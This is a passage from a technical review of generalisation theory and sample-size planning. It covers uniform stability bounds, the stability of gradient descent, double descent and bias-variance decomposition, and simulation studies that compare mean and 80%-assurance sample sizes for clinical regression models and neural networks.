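Most research on uniform stability concerns the gap between a model's true loss and its loss on its own training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on this gap also multiplies β by √n. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) gave the first substantial improvement, and *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2019) replaced the √n with logarithms. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) reduced the logarithms further. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed this factor's dependence on n.

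| Source | Year | Contribution of β to the gap, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2002 | β√(n log(1/q)) |
| Feldman and Vondrak | 2018 | √(β log(1/q)) |
| Feldman and Vondrak | 2019 | β log n · log(n/q) |
| Bousquet and colleagues | 2019 | β log n · log(1/q) |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 2026 | β log(1/q) |

Each bound also has a term of order √(log(1/q)/n), because the training loss is an average over a finite number of cases. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable methods whose gap is of order β + 1/√n with constant probability, so neither term can be avoided in general. The constants still matter in practice. With β = 1/√n and 10,000 cases, the explicit version of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound allows a gap of about 1.5 at 80% assurance, and reducing that to 0.1 would take about 2.3 million cases.

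Even a perfect bound on the gap between training loss and true loss would not limit the spread in performance, because the two losses can rise and fall together. Suppose each case comes with an irrelevant coin flip, and a badly designed method makes an error of the same size on every case. That error is 0.5 when half the training flips are heads, and it rises by β each time a head replaces a tail. The training loss then always equals the true loss, so the gap is zero, but the true loss has a standard deviation of β√n/2, which is 0.1 for 10,000 training cases and β = 0.002. A guarantee based on uniform stability alone therefore cannot avoid the factor of √n in McDiarmid's inequality. Developers could detect a bad draw from the training loss, but only after collecting the data.

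A small gap does not imply a low loss either. A method that ignores the data and assigns everyone the same risk has β = 0 and never overfits, but it may predict badly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out more generally in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that limits on overfitting cannot rule out a high training loss unless the model class suits the problem.

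### Stability of gradient descent

Researchers can rarely calculate β directly for a neural network, so they derive limits on it from the training process. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch training described earlier, in which a batch can be a single case. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proved that SGD is stable if it takes few enough steps.

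Their argument compares two training runs with the same random choices, on samples that differ in one case. Most steps use a case that both samples contain. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, roughly a single bowl, and the steps are small enough, these shared cases never drive the two runs further apart. A step that uses the differing case can separate them by at most 2M times the step size, where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights. The chance of picking that case at any step is 1/n. The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) gives the resulting bound as:

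β ≤ (2M²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

For example, suppose M = 1 and SGD makes one pass through 10,000 cases with a step size of 0.01. The step sizes add up to 100, so β is at most 0.02. McDiarmid's allowance is then about 1.8, which is useless, even though the loss is convex. To guarantee β ≤ 1/n, the step sizes would have to add up to no more than 0.5. A penalty on large weights often works better, because Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that penalised methods such as ridge regression can have β of order 1/n.

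Deep networks have a non-convex loss, so even a step on a shared case can drive the two runs apart. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain that each step can multiply the distance between them by 1 + sη, where η is the step size and s limits how sharply the loss curves. These factors compound, so if sη is 0.5/t at step t, an early difference can grow about 110-fold over 10,000 steps. If sη is 0.5/√t, the upper limit on its growth exceeds 10⁴², though two real runs may stay much closer together. To keep this limit small, earlier proofs required steps that shrink as 1/t, which is too fast for efficient training.

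Ma and colleagues avoid this restriction for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Rescaling the weights never changes the predicted class, so only their direction matters. In the main example, the weights shrink during training in a way that makes steps of order 1/√t change their direction only as much as steps of order 1/t would. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and changes fairly smoothly with the weights. It also assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest achievable true loss, which excludes networks that fit noisy data exactly. The bound applies only to the expected gap between training and true loss, so it does not limit how much that gap varies.

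Networks that fit any training data exactly pose another problem for uniform stability. Replacing a training case with an identical one that has the opposite label makes the network learn the new label, which raises its error on the original case from 0 to 1. So β = 1 whatever the sample size. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, use a weaker definition, which requires that replacing a random training case will, with high probability, change the prediction for a random input only slightly.

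One proven stability result concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It applies to the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the training data exactly. This network is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer passes on little more than a single combination of their outputs. Without such a bottleneck, later layers can destroy the stability, as happens in a constructed example.

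Unlike most proofs for SGD, this one does not require the weights to stay close when the data change. But it assumes that the early layers are stable, that training finds the smallest-weight solution, and that a network with bounded weights could have generated the labels. The bound grows quickly with depth. In a ten-layer network with a bottleneck at the second layer and a weight limit of 2 per layer, the bound multiplies the instability of the early layers by more than 500,000.

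Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, instead compute stability for a particular dataset. With the seed fixed, their software tracks the range of values each weight could take during training if any one case were different, and calculates the largest possible change in loss. It then allows for several replacements at once, to limit how much less stable the training method could be on other datasets. They make no assumption about the shape of the loss, but the bound is finite only if the weight ranges are finite, which the software checks. Their experiments range from toy datasets to large language models, where they cover only the final classification layers. The guarantee again limits only the expected gap. The Efron–Stein inequality could also use certified changes in loss to limit the performance spread, but it would require their average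 over training samples, not the value for one dataset.

### Instability without unreliable performance

All these results are upper bounds, so they show that stability is enough for a guarantee, but not that an unstable method needs more data. For example, a classifier could, at a given sample size, always make errors on exactly 5% of the population, but on a different 5% for each training sample. Replacing one training case can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so β = 1 and McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound. Yet every trained model has the same true error, so the performance spread is zero and the mean and assurance criteria require the same number of cases.

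Some forms of stability are necessary for learning. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error* that a weaker property called training stability is both necessary and sufficient for learnability in the PAC setting. Other researchers have shown that a problem is learnable in the limit of large samples only if some stable method can learn it. Neither result implies that when two methods both learn, the less stable one needs a larger sample.

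### Testing stability from outside

If theory gives no useful value for a network's stability, a developer might try to measure it. Kim and Barber (2021) asked how much data this takes in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*. They call a method stable if removing one training case has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of changing the prediction for a new case by more than a chosen amount. The tester may run the method any finite number of times, on real, resampled or simulated data, but can't inspect how it works. For every method and population, the test must wrongly declare an unstable method stable no more than, say, 10% of the time.

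The limiting factor is κ, roughly the number of available cases divided by the training sample size of interest. With both limits at 10%, the probability of correctly recognising even a perfectly stable method is at most 0.1 × (1/0.9)^κ. If κ = 1, this upper bound is 11%, barely better than declaring methods stable at random 10% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 20 times as much data as the model is trained on.

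Extra computing power can't overcome this limit, because a method might fail only when the data contain one rare value, and a tester who has never seen that value can't rule this out. Knowing that the fitted models are simple, such as linear functions, helps little, because the procedure that chooses among them may still be complicated. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) shows that testing remains hard under limits on computation, even if the tester can read the formula of each fitted model.

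A developer who plans to train on all 20,000 available cases therefore can't verify stability at that size without further assumptions, but could test the stability of models trained on 1,000 cases. Researchers who draw small samples from a large database have far more data relative to their sample size. For the samples of 1,434 women that Pate and colleagues drew from 1.87 million records, κ is about 1,300.

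## Theory for neural networks with more parameters than data

The large-sample formulas for regression need a single best set of parameters, which neural networks usually lack. Many sets of weights give a network the same function, and if it has more weights than training cases, the data don't determine some combinations of weights. The loss then has zero curvature in some directions, so the matrix H has no inverse and the covariance V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹ does not exist.

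### Different weights, same function

Swapping hidden units doesn't change a network's function, so a layer of 10 units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements. Two training runs could therefore learn the same function but end with weights that look unrelated. With ReLU units, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged, so the population loss is constant along a curve of weights. El Harzli and colleagues note that such symmetries often make it unrealistic to assume that a network's weights stay close together when one training case changes. Weight differences that come only from these symmetries don't affect performance.

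Having too few cases creates flat directions in the training loss that affect predictions for new cases. In a linear regression with 1,000 predictors and 100 cases, the coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly form a 900-dimensional space. The training loss is zero throughout that space, but the population loss varies, because vectors that give the same predictions for the 100 training cases can give different predictions for other cases.

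The training method determines which vector the developer gets. Gradient descent changes the coefficients only along the 100 directions that the training cases span, so it never alters the part of the starting point that lies in the other 900. If it starts from zero, it ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If it starts from random values, part of the random start remains in the final coefficients and affects the predictions for new cases.

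Deep networks can also retain the effects of their initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the random initial weights in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With plain SGD, small steps and batches of 128, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of SGD, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, eliminated it. The training method therefore partly determines whether differences in weights affect performance.

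### Bias and variance

For squared error, a standard identity shows how unstable predictions affect average performance. Let f(x) be the true mean outcome for an input x, and f̂(x) the prediction of a model trained on a random sample (and, for a network, with a random seed). Then:

E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction over all possible training samples. The second is the variance, which measures how far individual models' predictions scatter around that average. Averaging both terms over the population gives the mean excess error.

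This variance measures how unstable a model's predictions are, not how much its performance varies, and all of it counts towards the mean criterion. In the classical view, bias falls and variance rises as a model gains parameters. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat claimed in 1992 that this holds for neural networks as they gain hidden units. If so, very large networks should have very high variance.

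### A model that can be solved exactly

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out bias and variance for minimum-norm linear regression. In their simplest case, the predictors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is a linear combination of them plus noise of variance σ². Let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, and let g = p/n. As p and n grow with g fixed, the limits are:

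| | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| g below 1 | 0 | σ²g/(1 − g) |
| g above 1 | r²(1 − 1/g) | σ²/(g − 1) |

With 100 cases, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give:

| Predictors | Squared bias | Variance | Mean excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The fixed-parameter formula σ²p/n would put the variance at 0.9 for 90 predictors, a tenth of the value here. When p equals n, only one coefficient vector fits the data exactly, and it has to fit the noise as well as the signal. Some combination of the predictors hardly varies in the sample, and fitting noise through that combination takes very large coefficients. With many more predictors than cases, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm uses many small coefficients, so the variance falls again. Researchers call it double descent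 when the error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can first fit the data exactly, and then falls again.

The largest model in the table has low variance but still predicts poorly. With 1,000 predictors, its excess error is barely below the 5 that would result from predicting zero for everyone. Its predictions are stable mainly because they have shrunk towards zero. Hastie and colleagues showed that when the predictors are noisy measurements of a few underlying factors, the error can instead keep falling as p grows and reach its lowest value far beyond the point of exact fit, as often happens with neural networks.

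Their variance also holds the training predictors fixed, so it includes only the effect of noise in the outcomes. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, lets the predictors vary too, as they would in a new training sample. With 1,000 predictors, this makes the variance 0.56 instead of 0.11, and the squared bias is correspondingly lower.

### When more data make the model worse

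The same formulas give a learning curve if p stays at 100 and n grows. The last column shows the mean excess error of ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| Cases | Squared bias | Variance | Mean excess error | With best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 cases to 90 nearly triples the error. According to Nakkiran, this happens because, when n is just below p, only a small part of a new case points in a direction that earlier cases don't already cover. The model has to fit the new outcome, noise included, through that small part, which requires a large coefficient. In his simulations with 1,000 predictors, the test error peaked at 1,000 cases.

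Most sample size searches raise n after a failure and lower it after a success, which assumes that more data doesn't increase error. Such a curve breaks that assumption. Suppose the target is an excess error of at most 4. The mean criterion is met between about 28 and 71 cases, missed between about 71 and 125, and met again above that. A developer who calculated that 28 cases were enough and collected 100 to be safe would get a far worse model than with 28.

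The spread also grows near the peak. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, derived the distribution of the error as well as its mean. With 100 predictors, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.02 at 200 cases and 0.25 at 125. These figures average over the noise in the outcomes, so they understate the differences between single fitted models. Including that noise raises the standard deviations to about 0.2 and 1.4. A normal approximation with the noise included then gives these approximate sample sizes:

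| Target excess error | n, mean criterion | n, 80% assurance | Assurance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 3.8 | 35 | 134 | 3.8 |

The ratio jumps because, before the peak, the 80th percentile of the error never falls below about 3.9. To reach 3.8 with 80% probability, the developer needs enough data to get past the peak. Here instability widens the gap between the two criteria, as the stronger reading of the claim about neural networks requires. But high variance alone does not produce a high ratio. If the developer considers only samples larger than p, a target of 4 takes about 126 cases on average and 132 with 80% assurance. That ratio is only 1.05, despite the much wider spread, because the error falls so steeply just past the peak.

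Regularisation removes the peak if it is strong enough. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which keeps the model from fitting noise along directions in which the data hardly vary. Hastie and colleagues found that in this setting the best penalty gives lower test error than the minimum-norm solution at every value of g, and that cross-validation finds that penalty when the sample is large. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, for linear regression, optimal tuning also eliminates double descent in finite samples. Lin and Dobriban (2020) showed in *What Causes the Test Error?* that a small penalty can leave the peak in place if it stays fixed as the problem changes size.

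### Which source of randomness causes the peak

In linear regression that starts from zero, all the variance comes from the data. A network also has random initial weights, and later theory separates their contribution. If we trained a network on every combination of many samples and many seeds for the initial weights, we could measure each part of the variance. The effect of the sample alone is the variance between samples after averaging the predictions over seeds. The effect of the initial weights alone is the variance between seeds after averaging over samples. The remaining variance is an interaction, which arises when a seed's effect on the predictions depends on the sample.

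Lin and Dobriban calculated these parts for a two-layer linear network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while ridge regression fits the second. They also separated noise in the training outcomes from the choice of training inputs. In their main example, the signal has variance 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the penalty is 0.01. When the number of hidden units equals the number of cases, their formulas give:

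| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Training inputs alone | 0.14 |
| Initial weights alone | 0.13 |
| Interaction of inputs and initial weights | 0.79 |
| Interaction of inputs and outcome noise | 0.17 |
| Interaction of all three | 0.24 |

More than half of the total, 1.47, comes from the interaction of inputs and initial weights. Averaging the predictions of many networks, trained on the same data from different initial weights, would remove every part that involves those weights and leave a variance of 0.32. At the peak, averaging would therefore remove most of the variance that a developer might blame on an unlucky training sample, without any new data.

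Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reached the same conclusion for networks with a non-linear hidden layer, again with fixed random weights in the first layer. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the two interactions that involve both inputs and initial weights grow without limit at the point of exact fit, while every other part stays finite. One does so even when the outcomes contain no noise, so noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it. Averaging removes the peak, whether over initial weights, which requires only one dataset, or over independent training samples, which takes several times as much data.

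They also showed that a simpler split into two parts can mislead, because the result depends on which part is calculated first. In the example above, calculating the effect of the sample first and attributing the rest to the initial weights gives 0.32 for the sample and 1.16 for the weights. The opposite order gives 1.34 for the sample and 0.13 for the weights.

### Measured variance in neural networks

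Experiments on trained networks had already cast doubt on the classical view. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the 1992 experiments did not show variance rising with the number of hidden units. For each of several hidden-layer widths, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 bootstrap samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both bias and variance fell as the layer widened, even with only 100 training images.

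To separate the sources of variance, they also trained networks with 10 seeds on each of 10 samples. As width increased, the variance between seeds fell, while the variance between samples, after averaging over seeds, rose slowly and levelled off. They used the two-part split that Adlam and Pennington later criticised, so the variance between seeds also includes the interaction of seed and sample.

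Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance first rises with network width and then falls. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained a 34-layer network on each half, and repeated this for three random divisions. The networks ranged from an eighth of the standard width to four times the standard width. Bias fell as width increased and was larger than the variance, so the total error also fell steadily. No double descent appeared until they added wrong labels to the training data. The rise and fall in variance recurred with other datasets, network designs and loss functions. Greater depth reduced bias but increased variance.

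*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) measured the test error of deep networks without separating bias from variance. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) summarises its results. Double descent was strongest with added label noise. Some medium-sized networks did worse with more training data when trained for a fixed, large number of passes, but not with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fully fitted the data. The paper's proposed explanation, restated in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), replaces the number of parameters with "effective model complexity", roughly the largest sample that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Under this explanation, test error can rise when the sample size is close to that number, which depends on the length of training and the regularisation as well as the number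 of weights.

More recent work supports this account but suggests that the peak is uncommon in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that double descent also occurs in linear models and that researchers described it as early as 1989. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with scale, possibly because developers use early stopping and SGD.

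The solvable models also have a limited connection to real networks. Hastie and colleagues note that a linear model approximates a network well only if the weights hardly move during training, which is called lazy training. Most networks learn new features of their inputs as they train, and Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about lazy training may not explain this learning.

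### What high capacity implies about variance

A high-capacity network can fit almost any training data, including random labels. Many different fits are exact, so the network's variance depends on which one the training procedure selects and how much that choice differs between training samples. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses when it predicts new inputs. In experiments on CIFAR-10, larger networks could fit the training data more closely but did not necessarily use more effective parameters on new inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds that, past the peak, larger models can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can specify them.

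The number of weights is therefore a poor substitute for p in the regression formulas. For a network with a million weights and 10,000 cases, p/(2n) would give an excess log loss of 50, whereas assigning equal probability to two classes gives a total log loss of only 0.69. High variance is more likely when the training procedure can only just fit the data, particularly if the labels are noisy and regularisation is weak. A very wide network can have lower variance than one of moderate width trained on the same data, but adding depth may increase variance.

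## Simulation studies that compare average and assured performance

Theory gives assurance ratios for regressions with a fixed number of parameters, but no usable ratio for a neural network that a developer might train. Simulation can measure the ratio directly. A researcher invents a population, draws many training samples from it, fits a model to each and counts how many models reach the target performance.

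### The procedure

1. Specify the population, which means the distribution of the predictors and the rule that turns them into outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually choose how common the outcome is (its prevalence) and the C-statistic that the true model would reach, then adjust the coefficients until the population matches both.
2. Draw a training sample of n cases and fit the model to it.
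3. Score the model on a very large test set, so that the score is close to its true performance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh training samples.
5. Take the mean of the scores for the mean criterion, or their 20th percentile for 80% assurance, and compare it with the target.
6. Change n and start again from step 2, until the search finds the smallest n that passes.

Pavlou and colleagues drew 2,000 training samples at each n and used test sets of 100,000 people. That many fits is feasible for logistic regression, which takes a fraction of a second to fit, but slower models need a search that uses fewer fits.

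The simplest search is bisection. The software first doubles or halves n until it has one size that fails and one that passes, such as 400 and 800. It then tries 600. If 600 passes, the answer lies between 400 and 600, so it tries 500, and so on. This method is weak because it doesn't retest sizes. If 600 passes only because of a lucky set of training samples, all later tests will still be below 600, even if the right answer is above it.

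A Gaussian process search uses all the earlier simulation results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown smooth curve, here the learning curve. From noisy scores at a few sample sizes, it estimates the whole curve, with a margin of error at every sample size. The software then runs its next simulations at the sample sizes that will best locate where the curve crosses the target. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2023) also used Gaussian processes, but only to estimate expected performance, which is the quantity the mean criterion uses.

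Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, compared bisection with a Gaussian process search by running each 100 times on the same problem. Each run could fit up to 1,000 models, 20 at each sample size it tried. For a logistic regression with 10 predictors, a 5% prevalence and a target on the AUC, the sample sizes found by bisection under the mean criterion had a standard deviation of 12% of their average, compared with 3% for the Gaussian process search.

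Assurance is harder to estimate than mean performance. With 20 fits, the 20th percentile depends mainly on the fourth- and fifth-lowest scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the percentile's standard error is about 1.4 times that of the mean. When the target was set on the calibration slope for the same regression, the standard deviation of the assurance-based sample sizes was 36% of their average with bisection and 28% with the Gaussian process. The sample size from a single run could therefore easily be a third too large or too small.

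### Three tools for planning a sample

Developers of clinical models can choose between three software packages that set the sample size in different ways. The oldest, pmsampsize, does not simulate. It uses formulas for regression models, and the most demanding of these usually sets a target S for the expected calibration slope:

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here p is the number of predictor parameters and R² is the Cox–Snell version, which measures how much the predictors improve the model's fit. For a given R² and target slope, n is proportional to p. With a prevalence of 10%, a C-statistic of 0.7 and a target slope of 0.9, the formula requires 188 cases per predictor.

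The formula underestimates the sample size needed when the predictors are strong. It assumes that each person contributes roughly the same amount of information, but a person whose risk is close to 0 or 1 contributes very little, and a strong model gives many people such risks. With 10 predictors, a prevalence of 10% and a C-statistic of 0.9, the formula gives 360 cases. Pavlou and colleagues found that the median slope at that size was only 0.80. They proposed a correction that raises the number to 590 and the median slope to 0.88.

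The second package, samplesizedev, comes from Pavlou's group. It simulates logistic regression and Cox regression, which predicts the time until an event, and it can target either typical performance or the probability of acceptable performance. The third, pmsims, is the package that Shamsutdinova and colleagues introduced. It accepts any model that the user can program, although its built-in models are all regressions. Olaniran and colleagues compared the three packages on logistic regressions with 20 predictors and a target slope of 0.9:

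| Prevalence | AUC of the true model | pmsampsize | samplesizedev | pmsims, mean | pmsims, 80% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 2,788 | 3,346 | 3,403 | 5,562 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1,303 | 2,331 | 2,352 | 4,080 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 882 | 1,245 | 1,239 | 2,024 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 509 | 1,005 | 986 | 1,674 |

The first three columns give the sample sizes needed for typical performance, and the two simulation packages give similar results. The assurance ratio for pmsims is between 1.6 and 1.7 in every row. In the last row, switching from the formula to a simulation nearly doubles the sample size, a larger change than switching from the mean criterion to the assurance criterion.

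The assurance-based sizes may still be slightly too small. When Olaniran and colleagues fitted new models at those sizes, they reported a slope between 0.88 and 0.89. This must be the 20th percentile, because the mean at such large samples would be well above 0.9. If so, somewhat fewer than 80% of the models reached the target.

### The probability of acceptable performance

Pavlou and colleagues use the term "probability of acceptable performance" for the share of training samples that produce a model within the accepted range, here a calibration slope of 0.85 to 1.15. In their main simulation, the prevalence was 10%, the C-statistic was 0.7, and the number of predictors ranged from 4 to 28. The predictors were independent, normally distributed and equally important, and the fitted model had the correct form.

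The researchers first chose the sample size, n, so that the median slope was 0.9, the usual target. At that size, only 54% of models with 4 predictors were acceptable, compared with 60% with 6 predictors, about 73% with 12 and about 80% with 20. They then searched for the n at which 80% of models would be acceptable. With 4 predictors, this n was 2.7 times as large as the first. With 18 or more predictors, the two calculations gave similar sample sizes.

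A formula for the variance of the slope explains the pattern. If s is the mean slope, φ the prevalence, C the C-statistic and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, then:

Var(slope) ≈ s² / (2φ(1 − φ) n Φ⁻¹(C)²) + 2s²/(n − 2)

In the simulation, for example, a model with 10 predictors needed 2,460 cases to be acceptable with 80% probability, and the mean slope at about that size was 0.92. Φ⁻¹(0.7) is 0.524, so the first term of the variance is 0.846/121.8, or 0.00695, and the second is 0.00069. They add up to 0.0076, which gives a standard deviation of 0.087. The lower limit of the acceptable range, 0.85, is therefore 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, and the upper limit, 1.15, is 2.63 above it. Under a normal curve, 21% of models fall below the range and 0.4% above it, so 78% are acceptable, close to the simulation's target of 80%.

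Another search in the same paper gave 2,608 cases for this setting. The difference matters little because the probability rises slowly in this range, from 72% at 2,000 cases to 85% at 3,000. The variance formula is accurate in most settings, but it can understate the standard deviation by up to 16% when the C-statistic is 0.9.

The number of predictors affects the variance only through the mean slope and n, and does not appear in the variance formula itself. For a mean slope of 0.9, the pmsampsize formula requires about 750 cases for 4 predictors and 2,260 for 12, and the standard deviations of the slope at those sizes are about 0.15 and 0.09. With a standard deviation of 0.15, many slopes fall below the range and a few fall above it.

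The factor of 2.7 is not an assurance ratio as defined earlier, because the two calculations have different targets. One requires a median of 0.9 and the other accepts any slope down to 0.85. The means and standard deviations that Pavlou and colleagues report allow a rough calculation with the same target for both, assuming normally distributed slopes:

| Predictors | n for a median slope of 0.9 | n for an 80% chance of 0.85–1.15 | n for an 80% chance of at least 0.9 | Assurance ratio at 0.9 |
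|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 1,779 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 2,608 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3,991 | 7,000 | 1.8 |

With 20 predictors, the usual calculation seems to give 80% assurance without extra cases only because the acceptable range starts below the median target. A developer who wanted an 80% probability of a slope of at least 0.9 would need about 3,000 more cases. The ratio still falls as the number of predictors rises, whichever definition of success is used.

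### Measured assurance ratios

Olaniran and colleagues used the same target for both criteria, so their results give assurance ratios directly. The true models in their logistic regressions had an AUC of 0.80, and the targets were an AUC of 0.75 or a calibration slope of 0.9. These are the average answers from 100 bisection searches:

| Target | Prevalence | Predictors | n, mean criterion | n, 80% assurance | Assurance ratio |
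|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 5% | 10 | 320 | 444 | 1.39 |
| AUC | 5% | 100 | 3,190 | 3,671 | 1.15 |
| AUC | 20% | 10 | 111 | 152 | 1.37 |
| AUC | 20% | 100 | 1,145 | 1,311 | 1.14 |
| Calibration slope | 5% | 10 | 1,641 | 3,778 | 2.30 |
| Calibration slope | 5% | 100 | 18,314 | 23,654 | 1.29 |
| Calibration slope | 20% | 10 | 594 | 1,389 | 2.34 |
| Calibration slope | 20% | 100 | 6,696 | 8,704 | 1.30 |

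The AUC ratios are close to the 1.34 and 1.12 that large-sample theory predicts for excess loss with 10 and 100 parameters. This is expected because both measures depend on the square of small parameter errors. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive factor does not change the AUC, so only nine directions of error matter in a model with 10 predictors. The predicted ratio for nine is 1.36, which is even closer to the AUC ratio.

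The slope ratios also fit the theory, which predicted a little over 2 for 10 predictors and about 1.3 for 100. A fourfold rise in prevalence cuts the required sample sizes by nearly two-thirds under both criteria, so the ratios barely change.

Other kinds of outcome give similar results. For linear regressions with a target on R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, the ratios were about 1.3 with 10 predictors and 1.1 with 100. For Cox regressions with a target on the C-statistic, they were 1.2 to 1.3 with 10 predictors and 1.1 with 100. With a target on the calibration slope, they were about 1.8 with 10 predictors and 1.2 with 100.

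Individual searches were noisy, but averaging 100 of them removed most of the noise. The standard error of the ratio is only about 0.1 even for the most variable entry in the table, the slope with 10 predictors and 5% prevalence.

The assurance criterion can add more cases even when the ratio is lower. For the slope at 5% prevalence, it adds about 2,100 cases with 10 predictors and about 5,300 with 100 predictors.

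### Larger models at the same sample size and at their own

In these simulations, the small models are the least reliable and need the largest proportional increase in data, although statisticians generally regard large models as less stable. Both statements are true because they compare models at different sample sizes, so the results only seem to contradict the claim about neural networks.

Pavlou and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, models with more predictors were less likely to have an acceptable slope. At about 4,000 cases, 93% of models with 10 predictors had an acceptable slope, compared with 80% of models with 20. The difference was almost entirely due to the mean slope, which was 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger. The standard deviations were nearly equal, at 0.071 and 0.067. For excess loss, however, theory predicts that the spread also grows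 with the number of parameters when n is fixed.

If each model instead gets the sample size that its own mean criterion requires, the larger model has far more data. The extra data raises its mean performance to that of the smaller model and narrows the spread of its performance. A sample size that makes a model with 100 predictors good enough on average therefore already provides much of the protection against an unlucky sample.

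For a research team with a fixed dataset of, say, 4,000 patients, adding predictors lowers the chance of a well-calibrated model unless they carry enough new information. A team that is planning a study and has already calculated a sample size for average performance has the most reason to worry about an unlucky sample if its model is small.

Like the theory for regressions, these simulations support the weaker reading of the claim by Shamsutdinova and colleagues but not the stronger one.

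That pattern may not carry over to neural networks. The simulations make models harder to estimate only by adding independent predictors of equal strength, whose estimation errors largely average out. Adding parameters to a network would not steady its performance in the same way if a few directions accounted for most of the error, or if one poor set of initial weights affected every prediction.

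### Simulations with neural networks

Cheng, Petrides and Li (2025), in *Estimating the Minimum Sample Size for Neural Network Model Fitting*, simulated the kind of data that psychologists collect with questionnaires. Each person had 3, 5 or 10 characteristics. The outcome depended on these characteristics, products of them and noise, and in the more complex conditions also on squares and other non-linear terms. The networks had one to three layers of 10 units each and received only answers rounded to whole numbers from 1 to 5. Cheng and colleagues tried total sample sizes from 1,000 to 50,000 in 108 conditions, with 1,000 repetitions.

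They set two requirements for an adequate sample. First, the middle 95% of the networks' R² values must fall within a narrow band around the best achievable value. This limits the spread in performance but sets no target for the average. Second, 80% of the networks must outperform a linear regression fitted to 100,000 cases. This is an assurance criterion, with the linear model's R² as the target.

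In 89 of the 108 conditions, some size up to 50,000 met the second requirement. In the other 19, the predictors could explain at most 22% of the variance in the outcome. The share of networks that beat the linear model grew very differently in three conditions for which Cheng and colleagues give details:

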